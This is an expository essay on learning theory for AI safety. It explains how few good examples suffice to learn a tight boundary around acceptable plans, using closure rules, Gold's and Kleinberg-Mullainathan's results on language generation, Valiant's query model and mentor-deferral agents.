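### Learners that don't rely on nearness

The true rule is also seldom arbitrary. Parity is hard to learn with bumps, but it can be stated in one sentence. Bengio and colleagues observe that a learner could pick it up quickly if it were biased toward rules with short descriptions in some programming language, even though flipping any variable changes the label. They also note that if the bumps can sit anywhere, not only on possible cases, d + 1 of them are enough for d variables. For forty variables, that is 41 instead of 550 billion. If the rule is known to be parity over some unknown subset of the forty variables, there are only 2^40 candidate rules. Each random example halves the remaining candidates on average, so the learner needs about forty examples.

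The exponential bounds therefore apply to learners that use nearness alone. A learner that can judge a case only from examples close to it needs examples close to nearly every case it will have to judge, and the number of small neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of variables or steps. Other learners need as many examples only if the true rule could be anything, so that they can assume nothing about it.

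In Scott and Nowak's bounds for restricted sets of rules, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the tolerated error shrinks, provided the candidate regions have finite VC dimension. For a finite list of candidates, it grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The simple rule language from the tennis example has roughly 10^19 rules for forty yes-or-no variables. By their formula, about 38,000 good examples, without any counterexamples, are enough to choose a rule that, with 95% confidence, covers a share of the good cases within ten percentage points of the target and is no larger than the smallest rule on the list that meets the target. Searching the list may still take too much computation. And if even the smallest rule that meets the target includes poisoned burritos, the guarantee doesn't exclude them.

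## When are positive examples alone enough?

Restricting the allowed rules lets a learner cover the good cases from relatively few examples, but it doesn't by itself keep the bad cases out. Designers may also lack bad examples to learn from. They can collect good burritos from kitchens, but nobody knows what a representative sample of everything else would look like. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a similar remark about elephants and non-elephants in 1984. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) returns to the learning model he proposed that year. The learner receives only positive examples, though it may also ask about cases it chooses, and its rule must never accept a bad case. Without the questions, this is close to the problem of learning a tight boundary from good examples.

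### The closure rule

The standard method starts from a concept class and a set of good examples. The learner finds every rule in the class that accepts all the examples, and accepts a case only if all those rules accept it. The accepted cases form the closure of the examples. In the number game, with the class "odd numbers between a and b", the closure was the odd numbers from 3 to 19.

If the true concept is in the class, the closure contains no bad cases. The examples are all good, so the true concept accepts them and is therefore one of the rules that the learner found. The closure contains only cases that all of those rules accept, so the true concept accepts every case in it.

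This argument works for any number of examples and any distribution of test cases, so it covers a burrito that a planner searched for as well as one that a kitchen happens to make. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where this matters. People whom a classifier rejects change themselves until it accepts them, as a loan applicant might pay off debts to raise a credit score. Test cases then concentrate where the classifier is lenient, and a mistake that used to be rare can become common. The paper proves that for some classes, including the boxes described below, the closure rule keeps its error low whatever changes people can make.

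A learner that accepts a case outside the closure loses the guarantee, because some rule in the class fits all the examples but rejects that case, and that rule might be the true one.

All of the closure rule's mistakes are therefore false rejections. There may be many after one example, since the closure of a single number in the number game is just that number. The rate at which they disappear as examples accumulate varies enormously between classes.

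### Boxes

Suppose a burrito is good exactly when each of d measurements, such as its weight, temperature and salt content, lies within some range. The rules in this class are boxes in d dimensions, and the closure is the smallest box that contains all the examples. The learner can find it by recording only the lowest and highest value of each measurement.

The true box has 2d faces. Along the inside of each face, mark off a slab just thick enough to hold a fraction ε/(2d) of the good cases. If at least one example lands in every slab, the learned box reaches into all of them. Any good case that it misses then lies in one of the slabs, so it misses at most a fraction ε overall. The chance that m examples all miss a particular slab is (1 − ε/(2d))^m, which is at most e^(−mε/(2d)). With 2d slabs, the chance that the examples miss at least one is at most 2d times as large. Setting this equal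 to δ gives

m = (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

For a hundred variables, with ε and δ both at 0.05, that bound is about 33,000 examples. For twenty variables and an error of 0.1, it is about 2,700, whereas the bounds that assume only smoothness called for 10^20 or more. The two calculations measure error somewhat differently, but that can't explain a gap of sixteen orders of magnitude. The logarithm of d is also unnecessary. According to Attias and colleagues, the closure rule needs on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε examples for any class that always contains the closure. Boxes have VC dimension 2d, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

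A box limits each variable separately. If no good burrito contains more than a trace of botulinum toxin, the box allows no more than that trace, however much the beans vary, whereas a boundary based on total distance may let a lethal dose through. The box excludes the lethal dose only if the amount of toxin is one of the measurements.

### Dangerous combinations

Boxes can't express a rule about combinations, such as "bleach or ammonia, but not both", but a list of forbidden combinations can. Suppose each of forty substances is either present or absent, and each forbidden combination contains at most k substances. Under the closure rule, the learner forbids every combination of up to k substances that no good example contains. If k is 2 and no good example has both mango and cheese, the learner rejects every burrito that has both.

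A rule that rejects more than a fraction ε of good cases has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of accepting all m good examples. If the class has N rules, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε good examples are enough to keep the probability that any such rule accepts them all to at most δ. The table gives this number when ε and δ are both 0.05.

| Largest combination that can matter | Possible combinations | Good examples that are enough |
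|---|---|---|
| 1 substance | 40 | about 600 |
| 2 substances | 820 | about 11,000 |
| 3 substances | 10,700 | about 150,000 |
| 4 substances | 102,090 | about 1.4 million |
| 12 substances | 9.1 billion | about 130 billion |

Every row has forty variables, and the number of examples needed grows because the rules become more flexible. The last row covers the possibility that twelve substances are fatal together although any eleven of them are harmless. Better mathematical analysis wouldn't make that row's class of rules learnable from few examples. The class can label the 5.6 billion mixtures of exactly twelve substances in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 5.6 billion.

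The upper rows are more encouraging, and they hold even when good cases are rare. Even if only one in a trillion random mixtures is a good burrito, the number of examples needed doesn't increase, because the learner is given only good ones.

### Half-planes

A half-plane accepts everything on one side of a straight line. It amounts to a pass mark on a weighted score of two measurements, such as "freshness minus twice the salt must be at least 5". Half-planes have VC dimension 3 and two-dimensional boxes have 4, so half-planes are slightly simpler by that measure. If the learner sees both good and bad examples, about 3,900 are enough for ε and δ of 0.05, whichever fitting half-plane it picks, according to a formula in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989).

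No number of good examples is enough on its own. The closure is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the examples. Suppose the good cases are spread evenly around a circle. The rubber band then forms a polygon that touches the circle only at the examples. Every new good case falls outside the polygon, so even after a million examples, the learner rejects every good case it hasn't seen.

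A less cautious learner can't avoid this problem either. For any unseen point on the circle, some line separates it from all the examples. So a situation where the whole circle is good looks practically the same to the learner as one where a tiny sliver around one point is bad and half of the test cases fall in that sliver. To do well in the first situation, the learner has to accept nearly all the unseen points, but to do well in the second, it has to reject the sliver, which could be around any of them. The good examples don't show where it is.

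With only one measurement, the equivalent rule is a cutoff, like "at least 5". The closure rule then accepts everything from the lowest good example upwards, and (1/ε) ln(1/δ), or about 60, examples are enough. With a second variable, no finite number of examples is enough for this kind of rule, but a box with a hundred variables needs only 33,000.

If the good cases filled the disc evenly instead of lying on the circle, the polygon would soon cover most of it, but a guarantee for every distribution must also hold for the circle. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, concluded that learners need extra information about the distribution, and defined a model in which unlabelled examples provide it. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, show that a learner with samples from a suitable reference distribution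 can learn any class of finite VC dimension, though with a low average error instead of no false acceptances.

Discrete states are no easier. Weighted scores, a very ordinary kind of rule, have VC dimension 41 on forty yes-or-no variables, and the formula from Blumer and colleagues gives about 53,000 examples if the learner sees both good and bad states. But as Hanneke and colleagues point out, for every state there is a weighted score that rejects only that state. (It gives one point for each variable that matches the state and rejects only a total of forty.) The closure of any set of good states is therefore the set itself. A learner that sees only good states and makes no use of nearness has to list them one by one, so the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, reaching trillions for forty.

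### The general condition

A case that satisfies several rules lies in their overlap. If the rules are boxes, the overlap is another box. If they are half-planes, two of them overlap in a wedge, and more can form a polygon with any number of corners. The closure is built from such overlaps, so whether positive examples alone are enough depends on how flexible the overlaps are.

A concept class can be learned from positive examples alone if and only if it has finite VC dimension after adding every rule that requires a case to satisfy several of its rules at once. The number of examples needed is then on the order of (VC dimension of the enlarged class + log(1/δ))/ε. Balas Natarajan proved a version of this in 1987 for learners that must output a rule from the original class and make no false acceptances. Mihaly Gereb-Graus, Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive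 Examples*, and Jyrki Kivinen extended the theory to learners that can output any rule. Lee and colleagues describe the reception of these results as mostly negative, because they rule out learning even two-dimensional half-planes.

Hanneke (2024) proves in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that the VC dimension of the enlarged class equals the one-centred star number of the original class, which is easier to calculate. This number is the size of the largest set of cases such that some rule accepts them all and, for each case in the set, some rule rejects that case and accepts the others. A learner can combine these rules to reject any chosen part of the set and accept the rest, so the enlarged class can label the set in every possible way. Conversely, if a combination of rules rejects just one case in the set, at least one of its rules must reject that case, and that rule must accept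 all the others because the combination does.

The one-centred star number for boxes in d dimensions is 2d. If one point sits in the middle of each face, moving a face slightly inwards cuts off only that face's point. The number is infinite for half-planes, because any number of points can sit on a circle and a line can cut off any one of them alone. Ben-David, Mansouri and two co-authors, in the 2026 paper discussed next, credit Hanneke with using this number to establish the tight sample complexity for learners that can output any rule.

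The ordinary VC dimension can be misleading by comparison. Hanneke and colleagues give a class containing one rule that accepts everything and, for each case, a rule that accepts everything except that case. Its VC dimension is 1, the lowest a class with more than one rule can have. But if there are infinitely many cases, its one-centred star number is infinite, and the closure contains only the examples. Designers would be in this position if they knew that at most one burrito was fatal but not which one.

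### When the learned rule must come from the class

The closure may be much more complicated than any single rule in the class. For half-planes, it can be a polygon with thousands of sides. Designers might prefer a proper learner, which always outputs a rule from the class, perhaps because those rules are easier to inspect.

A proper learner must output a rule from the class it is learning. This restriction doesn't change which classes are learnable from both positive and negative examples, but it does when the learner sees only positive ones. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a class of two rules, one accepting the cases 0 and 1 and the other accepting 0 and 2. If every example is a 0, the closure (the set of cases accepted by every rule that fits the examples) contains only 0. Neither rule accepts only 0, so a proper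 learner has to choose between them. If it chooses wrongly, the extra case it accepts could make up half of the test cases, and more examples of 0 don't help it choose.

Natarajan had shown that a proper learner can avoid all false acceptances only if the closure is always a rule in the class. He conjectured that this condition was necessary even if the learner could make a small proportion of false acceptances. Ben-David and colleagues refute the conjecture with another small class. Each of its rules accepts only 1, only 2, or both 1 and 2 plus one number from 3 upwards. If the examples include many 1s and many 2s but nothing else, they show that the true rule is of the last kind but not which further number it accepts. The closure contains only 1 and 2, and again no rule matches it.

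The learner can instead pick the further number at random from a thousand candidates. Each wrong number then has at most a 0.1% chance of being chosen, so the expected share of false acceptances is at most 0.1% for any distribution of test cases.

Ben-David and colleagues call the general version of this property uniform exterior separability. For any tolerance, say 1%, there must be a fixed list length that works for every possible set of examples. The learner must be able to list that many rules from the class, all fitting the examples, so that no case outside the closure is accepted by more than 1% of them. In the class above, a hundred rules are enough, each with a different further number. If the learner picks a rule at random from the list, any given case outside the closure has at most a 1% chance of being accepted. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is properly learnable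 from positive examples if and only if it has this property and finite VC dimension.

The property fails if the rules overlap too much outside the closure. Suppose each rule accepts 1, 2 and every whole number above some threshold. If the learner sees only 1s and 2s and picks a threshold at random, its rule will almost certainly accept any sufficiently large number, whatever distribution it uses to pick.

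For a tight boundary, the random choice is a poor substitute for the closure. It keeps false acceptances rare only if the test cases don't depend on which rule the learner picked. A planner searches after the rule is fixed, so it may find a bad number even if the rule accepts only one. Where false acceptances are dangerous, outputting the closure seems better, even if the closure is complicated.

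### When the true concept is outside the class

The closure's guarantee depends on the true concept being in the class. Suppose ten ingredients of a burrito each contribute some salt, and a burrito is good if the total stays below a limit. A learner that assumes the concept is a box records the most salt each ingredient has contributed. Some good burritos get nearly all their salt from the cheese, others from the beans, and so on. With enough examples, the box will let every ingredient contribute nearly the full limit at once, so it will accept burritos with almost ten times the limit. If we drew burritos uniformly from that box, only about one in 3.6 million would be within the limit.

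More good examples make this worse, because the box only grows. The problem also can't be detected from these examples, since some box fits any set of them. Ben-David and colleagues note that when the true concept may lie outside the class, no method is guaranteed in general to approach the lowest error achievable within the class. This follows, they note, from results on a closely related problem, recognising inputs unlike the training data.

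Attias and colleagues prove that a class can contain a rule with zero error when nobody moves, yet every rule in the class can have an error of at least one half once rejected people can move to cases the rule accepts. This is possible because a bad case that the rule accepts can be too rare to affect the error when nobody moves, but everyone who can reach it may move there.

*Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai et al., 2009) drops the assumption that the true concept is in the class, at least for some natural distributions. One of its algorithms avoids false acceptances by asking for the labels of cases it chooses, another sometimes declines to classify, and neither relies on positive examples alone.

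Choosing a larger class to protect the guarantee can make the rule impossible to learn from positive examples alone. In the salt example, the class of ten-dimensional half-spaces includes the true rule, but it can't be learned this way for the same reason that half-planes can't. A designer who knows that only the total salt matters can instead add it up first. The rule is then a single cutoff, and about 60 good burritos are enough to learn it.

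## Is it easier to produce acceptable plans than to learn the boundary?

An agent asked to make a burrito needs only one acceptable plan, which it can find without knowing the whole boundary around acceptable plans. If any acceptable plan will do, finding one can be far easier than learning the boundary, sometimes taking two examples instead of thousands. Much of this advantage disappears when the plan has to accomplish a particular task.

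The relevant results come from the theory of formal languages, where a language is any set of strings. A plan is a string of actions, so the acceptable plans form a language. The learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It sees acceptable plans one at a time and never sees an unacceptable one. An imagined adversary chooses the order and can repeat plans, but must eventually show every acceptable plan.

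### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner that sees only sentences from a language can identify it, meaning that from some point on its guesses are always right. No learner can do this for every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

Suppose each plan is "stir n times, then serve". The infinite language allows any number of stirs, and each finite language allows only certain numbers. The adversary can defeat any learner as follows:

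1. Show the one-stir plan over and over. That might be the only acceptable plan, so the learner must eventually guess the language that contains it alone.
2. When the learner does so, add the two-stir plan and repeat both until the learner guesses the language with exactly those two.
3. Continue in this way, adding another stir each time the learner guesses the finite set shown so far.

If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, the adversary stays at that stage, and the learner fails on that finite language. Otherwise every number of stirs eventually appears, so the true language is the infinite one, but the learner never settles on it because it guesses a finite language infinitely often.

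Positive examples correct only one kind of mistake. If a guess is too small, some later example will fall outside it, but if it is too large, every example fits and its false acceptances go undetected.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification in 1980. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) restates it as a requirement that every language in the family have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that is not fully contained in any smaller language in the family that lies inside it. Once the learner has seen a language's tell-tale, it can guess that language without the risk that the true one is a smaller language inside it. Gold's infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its plans is itself a smaller language in the family. If we remove the infinite language, each finite language is its own tell-tale, and the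 learner can guess exactly the plans it has seen.

Even when identification is possible, there may be no fixed number of examples that guarantees it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in this setting the number can depend on the true language and on the order of the examples. Suppose one candidate allows all plans and the other allows only plans with an even number of steps. The learner can guess "even" until it sees an odd plan, but the adversary can delay the first odd plan by any number of examples.

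### Producing new plans instead

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed the task so that the learner outputs a plan it hasn't been shown after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are acceptable. They proved that one method succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages. The languages must be infinite because a finite one would run out of new plans. The method gets no feedback. It also assumes nothing about probabilities, whereas a language model samples from a learned distribution.

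One of their examples uses arithmetic progressions that run either upwards from a starting number or in both directions. An adversary like Gold's can stop any learner from identifying the progression. But a learner that has received 10 and 13 can already produce 16, 19, 22 and so on, which must also belong to it.

For harder families, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "critical" candidates. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t candidates, takes the last critical one and outputs its shortest new plan. Going down the list and keeping each candidate until an example contradicts it can fail, because if a candidate listed before the true language contains all of that language and more, no example will ever contradict it.

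Suppose the candidates, in order, are "any number of stirs", "a multiple of three", "an even number" and "a multiple of four", and the true language is "an even number".

| Stirs in the example | Candidates considered that fit | Last critical candidate | Stirs in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Any number | Any number | 1 (wrong) |
| 24 | Any number, multiple of three | Multiple of three | 3 (wrong) |
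| 4 | Any number, even | Even | 2 (right) |
| 8 | Any number, even, multiple of four | Multiple of four | 16 (right) |
| 6 | Any number, even | Even | 10 (right) |

The method works because the examples eventually rule out every candidate listed before the true language that omits part of it. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the true language, so the true language becomes critical and stays critical. Each critical candidate is a subset of the critical candidates before it, so once the learner searches far enough down the list to reach the true language, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a subset of it.

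The learner never finds out when it has made its last mistake. An agent that carries out its plans might therefore execute any finite number of fatal ones before then, so the guarantee alone is weak protection.

### How many examples are enough?

The closure, which is the set of cases accepted by every rule that fits the examples, gives a stronger guarantee. It only has to contain some new good cases for us to produce good plans, whereas learning the boundary requires it to cover nearly all the good cases.

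Li and colleagues define the closure dimension as the largest number of distinct examples that can leave the closure finite. One more example than this is always enough for the learner to keep drawing new plans from the closure forever without a mistake, and no smaller number is enough in general. Suppose two candidate languages share exactly 100 plans. The closure dimension is 100, because the adversary can show all the shared plans without revealing which language is true. A 101st distinct plan belongs to only one of the languages, so it identifies the true one.

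The closure dimension can differ greatly from the VC dimension. The table assumes that measurements can take fractional values and that there are infinitely many possible plans. The boundary column is for 5% error with 95% confidence.

| Possible rules | VC dimension | Good examples that are enough to learn the boundary | Distinct good examples that are enough to produce new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
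| Boxes with 100 measurements | 200 | About 33,000 | 2 |
| Half-planes | 3 | No fixed number | 2 |
| All no-cook plans, plus any finite set of cooked ones | Infinite | No fixed number | 0 |
| All plans, or all but one | 1 | No fixed number | No fixed number |

With boxes, a burrito is good if each of its measurements lies between the corresponding measurements of two good burritos. With half-planes, every point on the line segment between two good points is also good. In the third row, adapted from an example by Li and colleagues, the learner can infer nothing about one cooked plan from another, but it can keep producing no-cook plans forever.

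The last row is the class from Hanneke and colleagues in which at most one case is bad. After any fixed number of examples, the learner's next plan could be the fatal one, although a learner that never repeats a plan would make at most one mistake.

Richer languages can require an enormous number of examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with the original paper, studies languages recognised by finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read a plan one action at a time. For three candidate automata with ten states each and two possible actions, the paper's upper bound is 2^1000 examples, or about 10^301. Run side by side, the three machines have 1,000 combinations of states, so their languages could share a huge but finite set of plans up to 999 actions long. Arenas and colleagues also prove that some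 families of languages need a doubly exponential number of examples.

The paper also covers context-free grammars, which can describe plans with subtasks nested inside other subtasks. No algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples for every pair of such languages. For any program that stops after t steps, two grammars can be built that share exactly 2^t strings. A computable bound could therefore be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which is the halting problem and can't be solved in general.

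Many recipes are simpler than this because they move through stages without going back. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives a bound for partially ordered languages, whose automata can stay in a state but never return to one they have left. With three candidates, ten states and two actions, the bound is 2^28, or about 270 million examples. If the learner can check whether one plan of its choice is acceptable, the bound falls to about 520,000. Ten bad plans mixed in with the examples would raise it by only 30.

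All these figures assume an adversary who shows only plans that the candidates share. Ordinary examples may be much more informative. With two candidates, if 1% of the plans people make fall outside the shared set, 300 random examples have a 95% chance of including one and so identifying the true candidate.

### The cost in variety

A method can output only acceptable plans and still cover very little of the true language. Suppose the true language is the first candidate, which allows any even number of stirs. For each k, another candidate allows any even number up to 2k, but only powers of two after that. If the adversary shows 2, 4, 6 and so on, each twice, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method will output only powers of two. These plans are all acceptable, but they include at most 20 of the first million acceptable plans.

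In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied whether a valid generator has to give up breadth in this way when its examples are drawn at random. They required the probability that the generator can output anything invalid to approach zero, and the probability that it can output every unseen valid string to approach one. They proved that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including ones that predict text a token at a time, can't meet both requirements. The outputs of a generator that met both would exactly match the unseen part of the true language, so it would face much the same obstacle as Gold's learner. Negative examples remove this obstacle for every countable collection.

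The trade-off is milder if the generator is allowed to miss some strings. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei describe their earlier proof that one valid generator can always cover at least half the true language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. Half is the best possible guarantee, mainly because the adversary shows one string for every string the generator produces, so it can show about half the language's strings before the generator produces them. If the generator produces ten strings per example, the corresponding benchmark is 10/11.

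High average coverage can still leave large gaps. For example, an agent might produce an endless variety of burritos and still hardly ever produce a vegetarian one. Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage inside every sufficiently large region, and for some families no valid generator can guarantee more than zero coverage by this measure. If strings are arranged by two or more features, there may be no single best generator, because better coverage for one possible true language can mean worse coverage for another.

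### One plan for a given task

Narrow output is a problem only when people ask for something other than the same safe burrito every day. Kleinberg and Mullainathan model such requests as prompts, where the learner is given the beginning of a string and has to complete it. For an agent, the prompt could describe the task and the starting situation. They prove that generation in the limit still works, even for prompts that never appeared in the examples, if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of every prompt.

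However, they show that there may be no fixed number of examples that guarantees success, even with two candidate rules. In a kitchen version of their proof, both rules accept every burrito plan. For soup, one rule accepts only plans that blend before heating, and the other accepts only plans that heat before blending. After a million burrito plans, the learner still can't tell which order is acceptable for soup. If it only had to produce some acceptable plan, it would need no examples, because it could always make a burrito.

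Li and colleagues set a weaker requirement, under which the learner has to handle a task only after seeing enough distinct plans for that task. If the number of tasks is finite, then for any finite list of candidates, some fixed number of examples per task is enough. With infinitely many tasks, there may again be no such number, even for two candidates. Li and colleagues construct a pair that agree on exactly n plans for task n, so the learner may need n + 1 examples for that task.

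The agent therefore needs a closure that contains at least one plan for its current task. Learning the boundary requires more, because the closure would have to contain nearly all the good plans for each task. But the examples still have to be relevant. If the true rule is a box and the agent has seen good burritos of 300 and 350 grams, it can safely make one of 320 grams, but not one of 500. An agent that uses only plans from the closure can detect that it has none for the request and decline, so its error is a false rejection. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator would guess, because it has to output something every time.

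## How much does it help to ask a person about doubtful cases?

An agent that knows of no acceptable plan for its task can ask a person about a doubtful plan instead of declining the task. Depending on the kind of rule, asking can reduce the number of examples needed from hundreds of millions to a few hundred, or make almost no difference.

### Valiant's learner

The learner in Valiant's model sees only good examples and must never accept a bad case, but it can also ask whether a case of its choice is good. Valiant called the source of the answers the oracle in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) and suggested that it might be a human expert or a database. The tight-boundary proposal of the 2010s has the same elements, with a user who checks unusual cases in place of the oracle.

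Suppose a kitchen is ready to open when the staff have done everything on at least one of ten checklists, drawn from forty possible tasks. A learner that doesn't know the checklists can find them with one of Valiant's methods. When an example of a ready kitchen satisfies none of the checklists found so far, the learner goes through the completed tasks and asks whether the kitchen would still be ready without each one. If so, it drops that task and continues with the shorter set. The tasks left at the end form one of the checklists. Each checklist takes at most 40 questions to find, so all ten take at most 400. By Valiant's formula, about 520 examples give 95% confidence that the learner will reject at most 5% of ready kitchens.

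Without questions, the same problem can take about 260 million examples. Suppose each checklist contains one task, and every example shows exactly 31 of the forty tasks done. There are 273 million such states, and all of them are ready, because nine undone tasks can't include all ten checklist tasks. But for each state, the rule could instead be "at least one of the nine tasks left undone here must be done", which rejects that state and accepts all the others. A learner that must never accept a bad case can therefore accept only the states it has seen, and it has to see 95% of them.

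### Certifying the examples

Hanneke and colleagues worked out which classes of rules Valiant's learner can learn when each case consists of n yes-or-no values, ignoring his requirement that the computation be fast. The learner certifies a set of good examples by asking questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, until every rule in the class that fits the answers accepts all the examples. A class is learnable if and only if the learner can certify any set of good examples, however large, with a number of questions that grows at most polynomially with n.

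Boxes are an easy case because the examples with the lowest and highest value of each measurement determine the labels of all the others. With d measurements, the learner needs at most 2d answers, and it already knows them.

Once the learner has certified its examples, it accepts exactly the cases that every rule fitting the answers accepts. Like the closure rule, it therefore makes no false acceptances. It also makes few false rejections, because a short series of questions and answers can lead to only a limited number of final rules, so a final rule that covers thousands of random examples is unlikely to miss many new ones.

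Questions help most when an answer about one case gives information about many others. To adapt an example from Hanneke and colleagues, suppose a blade broke off a filling machine and fell into one of a million numbered jars, and the machine sealed that jar and every later one badly. If the learner can ask only about the jars' contents, it may have to ask about nearly all of them. If it can also ask about the seals, it can start with jar 500,000, halve the range after each answer, and find the jar with the blade in 20 questions.

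### Learning half-planes with triangles

Half-planes, which are pass marks on a weighted score of two measurements, can't be learned from good examples alone. Hanneke and colleagues show that they can be learned with questions:

1. Stretch a rubber band around the good examples to form a polygon.
2. Pick a corner of the polygon and extend the two edges that meet there. They form a wedge that contains the whole polygon.
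3. Close the wedge with a third line, drawn through another corner, so that the resulting triangle still contains the polygon.
4. Ask about the triangle's three corners. If all three are good, everything in the triangle is good, because a half-plane that contains three points also contains everything between them.
5. If any of the three is bad, try another corner of the polygon. Accept the first triangle that passes.

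At least one triangle must pass. If we slide the true boundary line towards the polygon until it touches a corner, the wedge at that corner lies entirely on the good side of the original line, so its triangle does too. The accepted triangle contains every example, and triangles have a VC dimension of only 7. About 9,000 good examples are therefore enough for ε and δ of 0.05, by the same formula that gave 3,900 labelled examples for half-planes.

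With d measurements, the learner builds the equivalent of a triangle from d of the flat faces that meet at a corner and one more that closes the shape. It needs on the order of (d² log d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples and d³ log³ d log(1/(εδ)) questions. For twenty measurements and the same ε and δ, that is roughly 150,000 examples and 5.6 million questions, ignoring constants. Reducing ε to 0.005 takes about 18 times as many examples but only 1.4 times as many questions. The computation is much harder to manage, because the number of candidate shapes can grow exponentially with d. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm exists.

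The questions can also be very odd. If 9,000 examples are evenly spaced around a circle, the polygon's edges meet at almost 180 degrees, so each triangle is long and thin. Two of its corners lie in nearly opposite directions from the centre, each more than 2,800 times the circle's radius away. If the measurements are grams of salt and chilli, the learner will usually ask about a burrito with a negative amount of salt or chilli.

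### Yes-or-no states

Weighted scores are no longer learnable, even with questions, when every measurement is yes-or-no. The possible states are then the corners of a cube. No corner lies between other corners, so for any given state, some weighted score rejects it and accepts all the rest, as in the case without questions. Even if every answer so far has been "good", the next state could therefore be the only bad one.

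With forty variables, there are 1.1 trillion states. A million examples and a million questions can show at most two million of them to be good. A learner that must avoid false acceptances has to reject all the others, even if they are all good.

The triangle method avoids this problem in continuous space by asking about points outside the region where the examples lie. Hanneke and colleagues' negative result assumes that the learner can ask only about corners of the cube. This is realistic for many states and plans, since a plan can't contain half of the step "turn off the gas", for example. Designers would then have to ask a different kind of question, perhaps about how much each step matters, or assume a narrower class of rules that can be learned without any questions, such as lists of dangerous pairs of substances.

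### When people give the answers

Valiant's oracle is always right, but people make mistakes. If a person answers the 400 checklist questions with a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, there is less than a 2% chance that every answer is correct. A wrong "yes, still ready" makes the learner drop a necessary task and then accept kitchens that aren't ready, while a wrong "no" only leaves an unnecessary task on a checklist, which causes false rejections. "No" is therefore the safer answer when a person is unsure. Putting each question to five people and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of any error to about 0.4%, but only if their mistakes are independent, so it doesn't help when all five overlook the same danger.

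People are also slow. At one answer a second, 5.6 million questions would take 65 days without a break. If each question were about a complicated plan that took an hour to check, answering them all would take about 640 years.

A person may have no reliable answer for some plans. Valiant required the teacher and learner to agree only on nearly all "natural inputs", and suggested that arguments about unnatural hypothetical cases might be meaningless. A burrito assembled by nanomachines is very different from the examples its judges learned the word from. A runnable judge like the one Christiano suggested would give a definite answer to every question, but the answer could still be wrong.

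The proposal that an AI flag unusual steps for the user to check has a weakness, because people have the least experience judging such steps. The proposal also doesn't limit the number of flags, which depends on what counts as unusual.

### Saying "I don't know"

"Knows what it knows" learning formalizes the idea of flagging doubtful cases. The learner may say "I don't know" but must never answer wrongly. In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the learner sees the answer each time it says "I don't know", but the number of times it says this must stay below a fixed limit, whatever cases come up and in whatever order. The limit therefore holds even if the learner's own actions determine which cases it sees next.

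In one of their examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With forty regulars, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner makes a prediction only if all the remaining pairs give the same one. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and is told the outcome, which eliminates at least one pair, so it says this at most 1,559 times. A learner that memorised each group separately might have to say it about a trillion times.

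The disadvantage of a "knows what it knows" learner is that it can't choose its questions. One good example and forty well-chosen questions are enough to settle a rule that requires particular values for some of forty yes-or-no attributes. For the same rule, a "knows what it knows" learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million (2^20) times, because most of the cases it meets may break several requirements at once, and then it can't tell from a "no" which requirements exist.

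Many of these questions are needed only because the learner must avoid both false acceptances and false rejections. A learner that rejects every case it is unsure about makes at most 41 mistakes on the same rule, all of them false rejections, provided that someone corrects it each time. If wrongly refusing a good plan is only an inconvenience, this is far better than asking a million questions.

### Deferring to a mentor

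An agent can also ask a person to take over, instead of asking whether its own plan is acceptable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if we could trust them never to carry it out. Handing over control avoids this problem because it relies only on the mentor acting safely.

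Their agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable ones until they cover a share β of the total probability, then judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better. Suppose some disaster has never happened. One model matches the real world until the disaster occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. As long as that model is among those the agent considers, any action that would immediately cause the disaster looks worthless, even though nobody has defined the disaster.

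The guarantee requires extreme caution. If the agent initially gives that model a probability of one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 for 99% confidence that the agent won't cause the disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero, but they don't give a limit on the total number of deferrals. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, michaelcohen (2020) concedes that the agent would require far too much computation and might never get much better than a human at a safe level of β. Rohin Shah comments on the post that the agent might end up always deferring.

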